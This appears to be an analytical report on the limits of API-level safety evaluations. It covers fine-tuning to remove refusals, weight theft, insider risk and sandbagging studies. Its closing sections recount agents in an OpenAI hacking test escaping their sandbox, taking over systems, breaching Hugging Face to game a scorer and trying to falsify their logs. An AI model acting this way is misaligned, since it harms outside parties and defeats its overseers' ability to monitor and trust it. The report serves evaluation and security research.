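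*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) concluded that defences that judge training examples or outputs one at a time are fundamentally limited in preventing misuse of fine-tuning. Testing the model after fine-tuning can also miss misuse. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* warns that a model can appear harmless in such tests and still be dangerous.

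Since then, the clearest changes have been to who can use the services. An approval process like Microsoft's for GPT-5 doesn't depend on spotting suspicious training examples, because the provider decides whether to trust the customer before training begins. It can still approve the wrong person, as can OpenAI's vetting for Daybreak. OpenAI's restrictions exclude new customers but offer little protection against someone who controls an eligible account. Google has instead expanded its service, offering fine-tuning for newer models and adding reinforcement fine-tuning.

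### Removing refusals and adding ability

Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to help with a dangerous task, or better at it. An evaluator who has already tested the model with its safeguards off has largely accounted for the added willingness, but not for the added ability.

Suppose a model refuses a share r of requests to break into the practice network, and succeeds in a share c of the attempts it does make. If we ignore classifiers and other outside protections, its overall success rate is

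s = (1 − r) × c

If a hypothetical model refused 90% of requests and succeeded at 20% of the rest, it would succeed at 2% of all requests. Fine-tuning that removed every refusal would raise this to 20%. An evaluator with a helpful-only version would already have measured the 20%, so testing the fine-tuning service would not change that estimate of what the model can do. It would still show that customers can get closer to 20% than the product's refusals suggest.

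If the training also raised the model's success rate on the tasks it attempts from 20% to 50%, the helpful-only test would no longer be enough, because a customer could succeed far more often than the evaluator had measured. Classifiers could still limit the damage, because they are separate from the model's weights and fine-tuning does not retrain them. If they stopped 80% of the requests, regardless of how likely the model was to complete each one, the customer would succeed 10% of the time.

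Providers sell fine-tuning partly because it improves performance. OpenAI tells customers that a small model trained on a larger model's answers can perform about as well as the larger one on a specific task. An evaluator who tested only the original small model could therefore underestimate what a customer could do with it. Also testing the larger model with its safeguards off gives evaluators a better idea of how capable the small one might become.

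Early testers of reinforcement fine-tuning reported a 40% improvement over standard models, according to Techzine's *Microsoft expands fine-tuning capabilities in Azure AI Foundry*. The figure is hard to interpret because a 40% improvement on a success rate of 20% could mean 28%, or 60% if the testers were counting percentage points. The testers also had reason to try the method on tasks where they expected it to work, and improvement in a business application is weak evidence of improvement in dangerous skills.

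The providers' limits leave customers little room to teach a model a whole new field. Microsoft's customers can upload files of up to 512 MB, or roughly 130 million tokens of English text, while developers train leading models on trillions of tokens. Fifty or a few thousand good examples are more likely to improve a narrow skill, or to teach the model to use knowledge it already has.

Charnock and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour that stays hidden under ordinary prompting, and so gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do. An outside evaluator may not be able to tell whether training added an ability or revealed one. This makes little difference to the risk assessment, because in both cases the customer can do something that the original test did not detect.

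Someone with a copy of the weights could do more than a fine-tuning customer, since that person could train the model without the provider's screening or limits.

### Giving evaluators the same service

Defenders of API-level testing can reasonably reply that a fine-tuning service is part of the API. If customers can use it, evaluators should be able to as well, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends. Evaluators could then fine-tune the model and test the result through the same interface, which would meet condition 1 again without their having access to the weights.

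The reply is a partial concession to the critics, because an evaluator who fine-tunes a model does more than send prompts and read answers. But fine-tuning gives evaluators far less than the access to activations and gradients that the critics ask for. Training takes hours at most, so evaluators could fit several rounds into even a short test, although preparing good examples would probably take much longer.

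Even with access to the fine-tuning service, evaluators might not find the most dangerous version of a model. Each set of training examples produces a different model, and evaluators can try only a few. The Microsoft employee's post mentions hundreds of customers using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Most of them presumably had ordinary business uses, but the number gives some idea of how many variations can come from one original model. Evaluators would do better to concentrate on the skills that matter most for serious harm and have experts help write the training examples.

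Evaluators would also need to test again when fine-tuning becomes available, which has often been months after a model's release. An evaluation before release may not cover fine-tuning, even if the evaluators had all the access customers had at release. Condition 3 therefore requires the later test, because the match must last for as long as the model matters. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows for such a reassessment but does not require outsiders to take part.

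There is little sign that outside evaluators have had this kind of access to recent models. Charnock and colleagues reviewed published accounts of evaluations up to January 2026, and their example of a company offering fine-tuning on custom data dates from 2023. They name no outside evaluator who fine-tuned a closed frontier model from 2025 or 2026 as part of a dangerous capability evaluation. They relied on public information, so they could have missed a private arrangement. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic might also allow fine-tuning, but the published descriptions do not mention it.

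Outsiders have sometimes used the public fine-tuning services instead. Davies and colleagues tested their ideas on OpenAI's service, but they were studying its defences rather than measuring how dangerous a new model could become. Any evaluator with a Google Cloud account could now fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash in the same way, if Google accepted the training examples.

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning for customers. An evaluation group that had never fine-tuned a model there before May 2026 now needs special permission to start, but an attacker who takes over an eligible customer's account can keep training models until 6 January 2027. After that date, models that customers have already fine-tuned will stay available until OpenAI retires the base models.

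## How much an attacker gains by holding the weights

A customer who fine-tunes a model must follow the provider's rules, and the provider can close the account. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model unobserved, train it on anything and keep trying for as long as they can pay for computing. Evaluators working through an API could still measure this risk if they had a helpful-only version with the classifiers off, and if full control of the weights added little to what that version can do. The same test would then cover theft, open release and misuse by customers.

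### The parts of the gap

An attacker with a copy of the weights has four advantages over one with a customer account. The table extends the invented example of the practice network. In that example, the model refuses 90% of requests, classifiers stop 80% of the rest, and the model succeeds in 20% of the attempts it makes. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more.

| Change | Chance of success | Does API-level testing with safeguards off capture it? |
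|---|---|---|
| None: the product as sold | 0.4% | Not applicable |
| No refusals | 4% | Yes, with a helpful-only version |
| No filters or monitoring | 20% | Yes, if the developer switches off the classifiers and does not ban the evaluators |
| Training on the harmful task | 50% | No, unless evaluators can fine-tune |
| Ten private attempts instead of one | 99.9% | Yes, as far as the evaluators' time and usage limits allow |

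Evaluators who cannot fine-tune the model but can make ten attempts would measure a success rate of 89%, so they would miss little. On a harder task, where the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts give a 1% chance of success. Training that raises the single-attempt rate to 10% would raise that chance to 65%. Added training therefore matters most for tasks that the model almost never completes without it, and an API-level test would show little danger on those tasks.

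Evaluators should assume that someone who steals a model's weights can remove its refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. They know of no defence designed to survive fine-tuning that has lasted more than several hundred training steps when other researchers attacked it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, warn that tests of such defences can easily make them look more durable than they are.

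Removing a model's refusals helps an attacker only if the model stays capable. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts an attack as a failure if the model complies but has lost its fluency or usefulness, and *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing altered models, measures both harmfulness and general ability. A developer can probably make a helpful-only version that loses no more capability than a thief's version would, so testing it is more likely to overstate what an attacker gains by removing refusals than to understate it.

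The first two changes can matter a great deal for 2026 models, as GPT-6 Astra's results with Daybreak Blue showed. Anthropic also sells Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic reported cybersecurity results for Claude Opus 4.8 "operating without safeguards", which are closer to what a thief would get than results for the product.

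Results were more reassuring when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful influence campaigns. The fully trained model refused, and a helpful-only version fell well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously. Someone who stole the weights would therefore gain little by removing the refusals, although the test does not show how much more capable they could make the model with further training.

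### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

The most direct evidence on added training comes from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 117 billion weights that OpenAI released in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a nearly finished version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

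The team first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its performance on a general science benchmark. For biology, the team then trained it to use a web browser and to answer specialist questions, including some about mistakes in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

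The team mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its High level of capability in both fields. In biology, the team used a helpful-only version of o3 to represent what someone might get from it by jailbreaking. The team also tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but did not give them the same malicious training, so their scores understate their worst case.

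In OpenAI's biology tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and lower on everything else. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which used the release version, put o3 ahead on the laboratory questions too. Across four tests by SecureBio, the trained model performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it for this.

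Much of the improvement in biology came from changes that an API-level evaluator could reproduce. On long questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the overall gain in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. An evaluator with API access to a helpful-only model could connect it to a browser, but would miss any gain from training the model to use the browser better.

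The cybersecurity training made little difference. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and OpenAI reports that the trained model scored three percentage points below o3. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, using tools incorrectly or giving up too early.

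Wallace and colleagues also estimated the value of repeated attempts. They modelled the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

In this formula, p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for attempts that tend to fail together. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones, so with p at 10% the chance of success is about 65% instead of almost 100%. The team fitted the formula to its results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker looking for flaws in a private copy of some software could make that many attempts, but would probably attract attention on a live system. API-level evaluators can make the same estimate if their usage limits allow enough repeated runs.

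OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either field, even after the malicious training. The study found that releasing the model might slightly increase the biological abilities of open-weight models but would not greatly advance them. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI was assessing a model it wanted to release, which gave it a reason to prefer a reassuring answer, but it asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. The changes included more training data on laboratory mistakes and tests of stronger scaffolds. OpenAI acknowledged that its training sets were still small and its tools fairly simple, and that a more thorough attacker might do better.

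### Larger models in 2026

The gpt-oss study tested whether malicious training could push a model over the High threshold. Astra doesn't need that test in cybersecurity, because OpenAI already places it above the next threshold, Critical. Evaluators can find abilities at that level without having the weights. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an expert-led test in which Astra combined previously unknown flaws to escape a web browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. An outside team could run a similar test through an API if it had access to a version that did not refuse. A thief might improve Astra further, but the test would already have shown that the weights are dangerous.

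Models that appear to be safely below a threshold are the harder cases. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that their cybersecurity training did so little, because gpt-oss already had extensive training in using tools and completing tasks. Leading models in 2026 have probably had even more, so an attacker may have less to add.

But the same study gives a reason to expect the opposite. If general weaknesses held gpt-oss back, specialist training might help a newer model that lacks most of those weaknesses more. Some developers also deliberately omit specialist training. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, writes that Opus 5 is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Someone with the weights could try to add that training. Mythos 5.1 does substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests that Anthropic reports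 for both models. However, the two may differ in size and in many other ways, so the difference does not measure how much a thief could improve Opus 5 with further training.

Developers can also remove dangerous material from the data before training. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether this had weakened the model, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but was trained on the full amount. After training to remove refusals, the two performed similarly in biology. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by putting the missing text back, though the team did not test this.

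Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that more thorough filtering has worked better in other studies, and it can leave a model without much of the relevant knowledge. An attacker might restore some of that knowledge by training the model, but might not need to. In one experiment, a model that lacked knowledge about biological threats could still answer questions about them when the prompt included a textbook or paper with the answer. An API-level evaluator can test for this by putting the same documents in the prompt.

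A larger model also costs more to alter. gpt-oss-120b fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, whereas a stolen flagship model would probably need many processors just to run, and more to train. A few million dollars might buy much less improvement in the larger model.

In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Developers can run the same kind of test on closed models, and according to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI had already run benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. For now, the gpt-oss study is reasonable evidence that a modest amount of specialist training adds little to a model that already has broad training, but it is weak evidence about a much stronger model whose developer has withheld that specialist training.

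### Tampering with a model to test it

Che and colleagues measured how much more evaluators find when they can alter a model as well as prompt it. They applied eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. This produced 64 versions with less knowledge of biology that could be used for harm, and they added one that other researchers had published. They tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of attack that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations.

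The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The best version from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to chance. The most successful prompts raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. Tampering raised seven of the eight models to between 57% and 71%. The eighth model reached only 36%, but unlearning had already badly damaged its general ability. No attack used more than 128 examples for fine-tuning, and for most of the methods a single training step recovered over 25 percentage points.

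A thief would therefore have gained a lot from these weights. For one of the most successful unlearning methods, an evaluator limited to prompts would have measured a score of 28%, while someone who could alter the model would have reached 66%. But the original model, before unlearning, scored 70% without any attack, 71% after tampering and 75% with the best prompt. An evaluator with API access to that version would have found almost everything that tampering later recovered. A developer that relies on unlearning therefore has to include the earlier version in its "safeguards off" testing.

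The study also tested whether tampering can predict failures under prompts that evaluators have not thought of, using the five prompt attacks as stand-ins for unknown ones. For 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well as that attack on 60 of the 65 models.

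Fine-tuning results can serve as a cautious upper estimate of what customers might achieve with prompts, although the estimate may be far too high. Milder changes, such as disturbing the activations or fine-tuning on harmless text, better predicted which models would be most vulnerable to prompts. Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict the success of the worst prompt attack. The correlation between prediction and result was 0.77 without tampering among the four and 0.83 with it. That improvement is modest, and every model in the study was derived from the same small model. A parallel experiment on refusals used only nine models, too few to show a reliable correlation with the five prompt attacks.

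### Abilities that prompts don't bring out

A model might also hold back an ability during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. To study this, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). Because the password restores the stronger answers, researchers can be sure the ability is still there when they try to recover it by other means. Hofstätter and colleagues built on this work in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities in that study, while a simple form of steering failed.

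In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested a harder case in which one team hid models' abilities and another looked for them. The first team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. The second team spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and examining activations, but was not allowed to train them. It classified only one of the five correctly, and wrongly labelled all three normal models as underperforming deliberately.

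In a second phase, the searchers could also fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. These false alarms are a problem for detecting sandbagging but matter much less for estimating what a thief could do.

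Taylor and colleagues also found that training the models not to refuse did not bring out the hidden abilities. A helpful-only version could therefore attempt every task and still perform below its real level. They suggest that such training could accidentally cause the problem if the model learns to quietly give worse answers instead of openly refusing.

Developers do look for deliberate underperformance. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's account of a check on 1,000 transcripts from dangerous capability tests, some from a helpful-only version. Another Claude model looked for refusals, deliberate mistakes and signs that the model had considered either. A check like this could catch a model that writes down its intention to underperform. It would be less useful against models like those in the auditing game, whose makers trained them to imitate a weaker model without having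 to reason about it.

Research from 2026 suggests that deeper access may add little once evaluators can fine-tune. Le and colleagues changed the activations of 11 password-locked models and recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about the same as fine-tuning. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that its methods for restoring hidden abilities also require access to the weights, and that ordinary fine-tuning already works for anyone with that access.

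All these models hid their abilities because researchers had trained them to, and they may have been unusually easy to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that success against an easy model is better evidence of the model's weakness than of the method's strength, and introduces models that better resist both prompting and further training. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers a model that resists reinforcement learning by avoiding the attempts that training would reward. Evaluators could underestimate such a model's abilities even with full control of the weights, and so could a thief who used the same method.

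There is little evidence so far that leading models hide dangerous abilities this well in ordinary tests. But a brief round of fine-tuning takes few resources, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples of the test task as a precaution, to remove any sandbagging. Outside evaluators who can fine-tune could do the same, but they would need examples of the task done correctly. They may not be able to complete tasks with many steps themselves, such as breaking into the practice network.

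## Theft, insiders and use inside the developer

The risk from theft depends on both what a thief could do with a model's weights and how likely anyone is to get them. Evaluators can't measure that likelihood by sending prompts, because it depends on the developer's networks, buildings and staff. A thief, or an employee who misuses an internal version, has access that API-level evaluators usually lack, which breaks condition 1. Accidents during the developer's own use of a model break condition 4, because they can cause harm without a malicious customer.

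### Attackers and security levels

Discussions of theft usually use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, each able to do everything the classes below it can. They also defined five matching security levels, so a company at level 3 can hold off attackers up to class 3.

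*Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes three of the five security levels. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops organised criminals and insiders, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for data centres at level 5, assumes that attackers have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art".

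To decide what each level requires, RAND listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company with basic protections. A defence belongs in the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods scored 1 for the three weaker classes but higher for class 4 or 5, so a company needs special defences against them only if it expects very capable attackers, such as states. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones.

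The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice than copying a document. But customers expect the model to be available at all times, so the company cannot simply disconnect the computers that hold it. To use stolen weights, thieves also need computing power and the model's architecture. RAND did not expect either requirement to stop them, since running a model is far cheaper than training one and the architecture is harder to protect than the weights.

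### What developers say and who has checked

According to the FAR.AI talk, where developers stand on RAND's scale is not public. The speaker also says that some weights are still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although companies will probably restrict them to data centres.

OpenAI's security drew the most public criticism in 2026. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters investigation published in The Indian Express, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said some employees had complained to top leaders and the board that controls were so lax that foreign governments could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, where anyone with access could see details of many projects. Three of the five people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal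 tools, including the isolated environments where it tests models.

OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, the executive leading a new security effort moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto it.

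Outsiders have checked only parts of this. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings about the Hugging Face incident in July, but that check is much narrower than a public rating of how well OpenAI protects its weights. METR and the research group Redwood Research also investigated the incident, but their work did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes.

Actual break-ins may have been the most revealing checks. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July to get into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there into some internal systems, including the main code repository. In late October the start-up Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts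 and basic user account records. Neither firm is known to have reached any model weights.

Hacktron's account also suggests that RAND's scores may be out of date. The scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and RAND warned that some methods might become much more or less feasible. If three people with a commercial model can get into an AI company's internal systems, attackers in the weaker classes may now manage what once required a larger team.

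In April, US Senator Banks's office (2026) announced letters asking nine firms how they manage insider threats and whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models. The firms can describe their defences in reply, but someone else has to check those descriptions. Another RAND report, which studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, lists verification and enforcement among the four elements such rules need to work.

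### The record of theft

Few cases of stolen weights are known, according to a Reuters report on letters that Representative Ro Khanna sent to AI firms on 30 September 2026. In 2024 RAND counted one clear case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited the leak of LLaMA, which Meta had already shared with outside researchers, and a leak that the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024.

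Attackers took less in other known break-ins. In 2023 an outsider hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

A short record without thefts is weak evidence that theft is rare. Suppose five companies each guard a leading closed model for four years, which makes 20 company-years, and that each has the same yearly probability t of losing the weights. If every theft becomes public, the chance of seeing none is

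(1 − t)^20

If a company's yearly probability of theft were 0.5%, the record would show no thefts 90% of the time, and it would still show none 36% of the time if the probability were 5%. Ruling out a probability of 0.5% or more with 95% confidence would take about 600 company-years without a theft.

If only one theft in four becomes public, the record is even less informative. With a 5% chance of theft per company per year, the chance of hearing about none in 20 company-years rises to 78%.

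RAND gives reasons to think that the public misses many attacks. Most long-running intrusions by skilled groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that steals a model to use it quietly has no reason to announce the theft. Someone who wants to sell the weights or post them online is more likely to leave a public trace, so the lack of known cases is better evidence about this kind of thief than about states.

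Outsiders have repeatedly broken into the companies' systems, which suggests that a theft probability close to zero is too optimistic. But getting into a chat channel or a code repository is much easier than copying terabytes from a well-guarded server, and nobody has published enough about the defences in between to show how much easier.

### Insiders

An insider can copy the weights or misuse an internal version of the model that has fewer safeguards. Copying gives the insider, or whoever receives the copy, everything an outside thief would have. An insider who misuses an internal version does so on the company's computers, where colleagues may notice and cut off access, but doesn't have to move terabytes of data or pay for computing.

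Experts disagreed about many of the threats on RAND's list but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. Most of the documented cases involve stolen information. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations (U.S. Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Colleagues had found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September, about two days after it was installed, and security staff later found a similar device in the engineer's bag (CBS News, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device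 in company offices*). Prosecutors have since alleged that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). These are allegations, and OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

Technical ideas can be harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, and that such leaks could make dangerous capabilities easier to develop. A rival could use the ideas to build its own model, which tests of the original would not cover.

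None of these cases involves an employee using an internal model to cause serious harm, but the opportunity exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had at least one highly capable research model that only a small number of its staff used and that it did not intend to release. If evaluators had the same version of such a model, with the same safeguards missing, API-level testing could measure what an employee might do with it. To find out whether anyone would notice the misuse, evaluators would have to test the company's monitoring.

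### Comparing the routes

A developer deciding where to spend its effort needs to know how much each route adds to the risk. Suppose that 10,000 malicious customers use a model, and that each has a one in ten million chance per year of causing a disaster with it. The expected number of disasters per year through the public interface is

10,000 × 0.0000001 = 0.001

or one in a thousand years. Now suppose that a thief with the weights would cause a disaster with probability 0.2. If the yearly probability of theft is t, theft adds 0.2 × t. The two routes are equal when

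t = 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005

Theft therefore carries more risk than all customers combined if its probability is above 0.5% a year. By the earlier calculation, a record of 20 company-years without a theft is far too short to show that the probability is below that.

The 0.2 may be too high because it assumes that the thief wants to cause a disaster. A state might steal a model to help its companies or intelligence service. If only one thief in ten would use the weights for mass harm, or pass them to someone who would, the figure falls to 0.02 and the threshold for theft rises to 5% a year.

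API-level tests can change the comparison too. If evaluators find that a helpful-only version of the model offers almost no help with a disaster, and the thief's chance of causing one falls from 0.2 to 0.002, theft would have to be 50% likely each year to match the original risk from customers. The model's weakness would probably lower the risk from customers as well. Such a test can show whether the security of the weights matters much, though it doesn't measure that security and might understate what a thief could achieve by training the model further.

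The table adds insiders and sets the yearly probability of theft at 1%. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Calculation | Expected disasters per year | What API-level tests can help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 10,000 people × 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | Each customer's chance of success, with safeguards on |
| Theft | 1% chance of theft × 0.2 | 0.002 | The 0.2, using a version without safeguards |
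| Insider misuse | 500 employees × 1 in 100,000 who try × 0.1 | 0.0005 | The 0.1, using the internal version |

Customers account for less than a third of the total risk of 0.0035. Halving their chance of success would reduce the total by 14%, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it by 29%. If the probability of theft were 0.1%, customers would account for most of the risk, and improving the product's safeguards would be the better investment. Which investment is better depends mainly on numbers that nobody has measured well, including how many employees would ever try such a thing.

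### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, and no customer or thief was involved.

The test, called ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model has to build a working attack on a piece of software. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers used in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the harmful activity came from an internal research model, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Sol played a smaller part. Each agent, or running copy of a model, had its own isolated environment without direct internet access but could fetch software through a shared internal service.

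Agents had begun using this service during training in May to leave notes for one another, and on 26 May some used it to get onto the internet. An internal team saw some of this, but the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not know how significant it was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

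The agents' activity overwhelmed the service on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, removed the agents' access, and then blocked the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's account that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

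By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board. Two days later, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them. On 11 July, agents began running commands on Hugging Face's systems. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of those systems to having administrator access across several groups of computers. They ran code on 41 of the programs that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and limited private data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

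Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, the company did not know whether the attacker had used a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems, where agents had also gained administrator control of a research cluster. It connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role in a statement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

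According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI says the agents' motive was to cheat by finding the test answers online. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a general way to fool the scorer. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but their written reasoning shows they wrongly assumed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

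The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs available to its graders and monitors. This matters for API-level testing because evaluators often judge a model by reading such transcripts.

METR's investigation also had limits. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, which were too long to read in full. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information, although METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. It also acknowledges considering how its report might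 discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

### Harm without a malicious user

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked companies that summer.

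These incidents show that condition 4 can fail, because harm reached other companies without passing through any customer's account. They do not show that this route leads to disaster, because the damage to Hugging Face was far below what OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts as severe harm.

API-level testing could have given some warning. METR's test in June had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and a similar test of the internal research model might have revealed the same tendency. But it could not have exposed the weaknesses in OpenAI's shared software service. It also would not have shown that staff would let a run continue after an alert, or that the company would take a week to connect the attack with its own agents. An employee misusing a model in the same environment might have gone unnoticed for just as long.

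OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the agents' actions. It also reports that, in preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. METR did not check these claims. If they are right, someone testing the product with its safeguards on would have found little sign of danger, and that finding would have been accurate for the product.

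The incident also complicates the case for giving evaluators models without safeguards, since the harm came from this kind of test. Outside evaluators who run such models on their own tasks need containment at least as good as the developer's, and OpenAI's failed. This failure is a reason to run the tests more securely, but they are still needed to find out what a thief or an insider could do.

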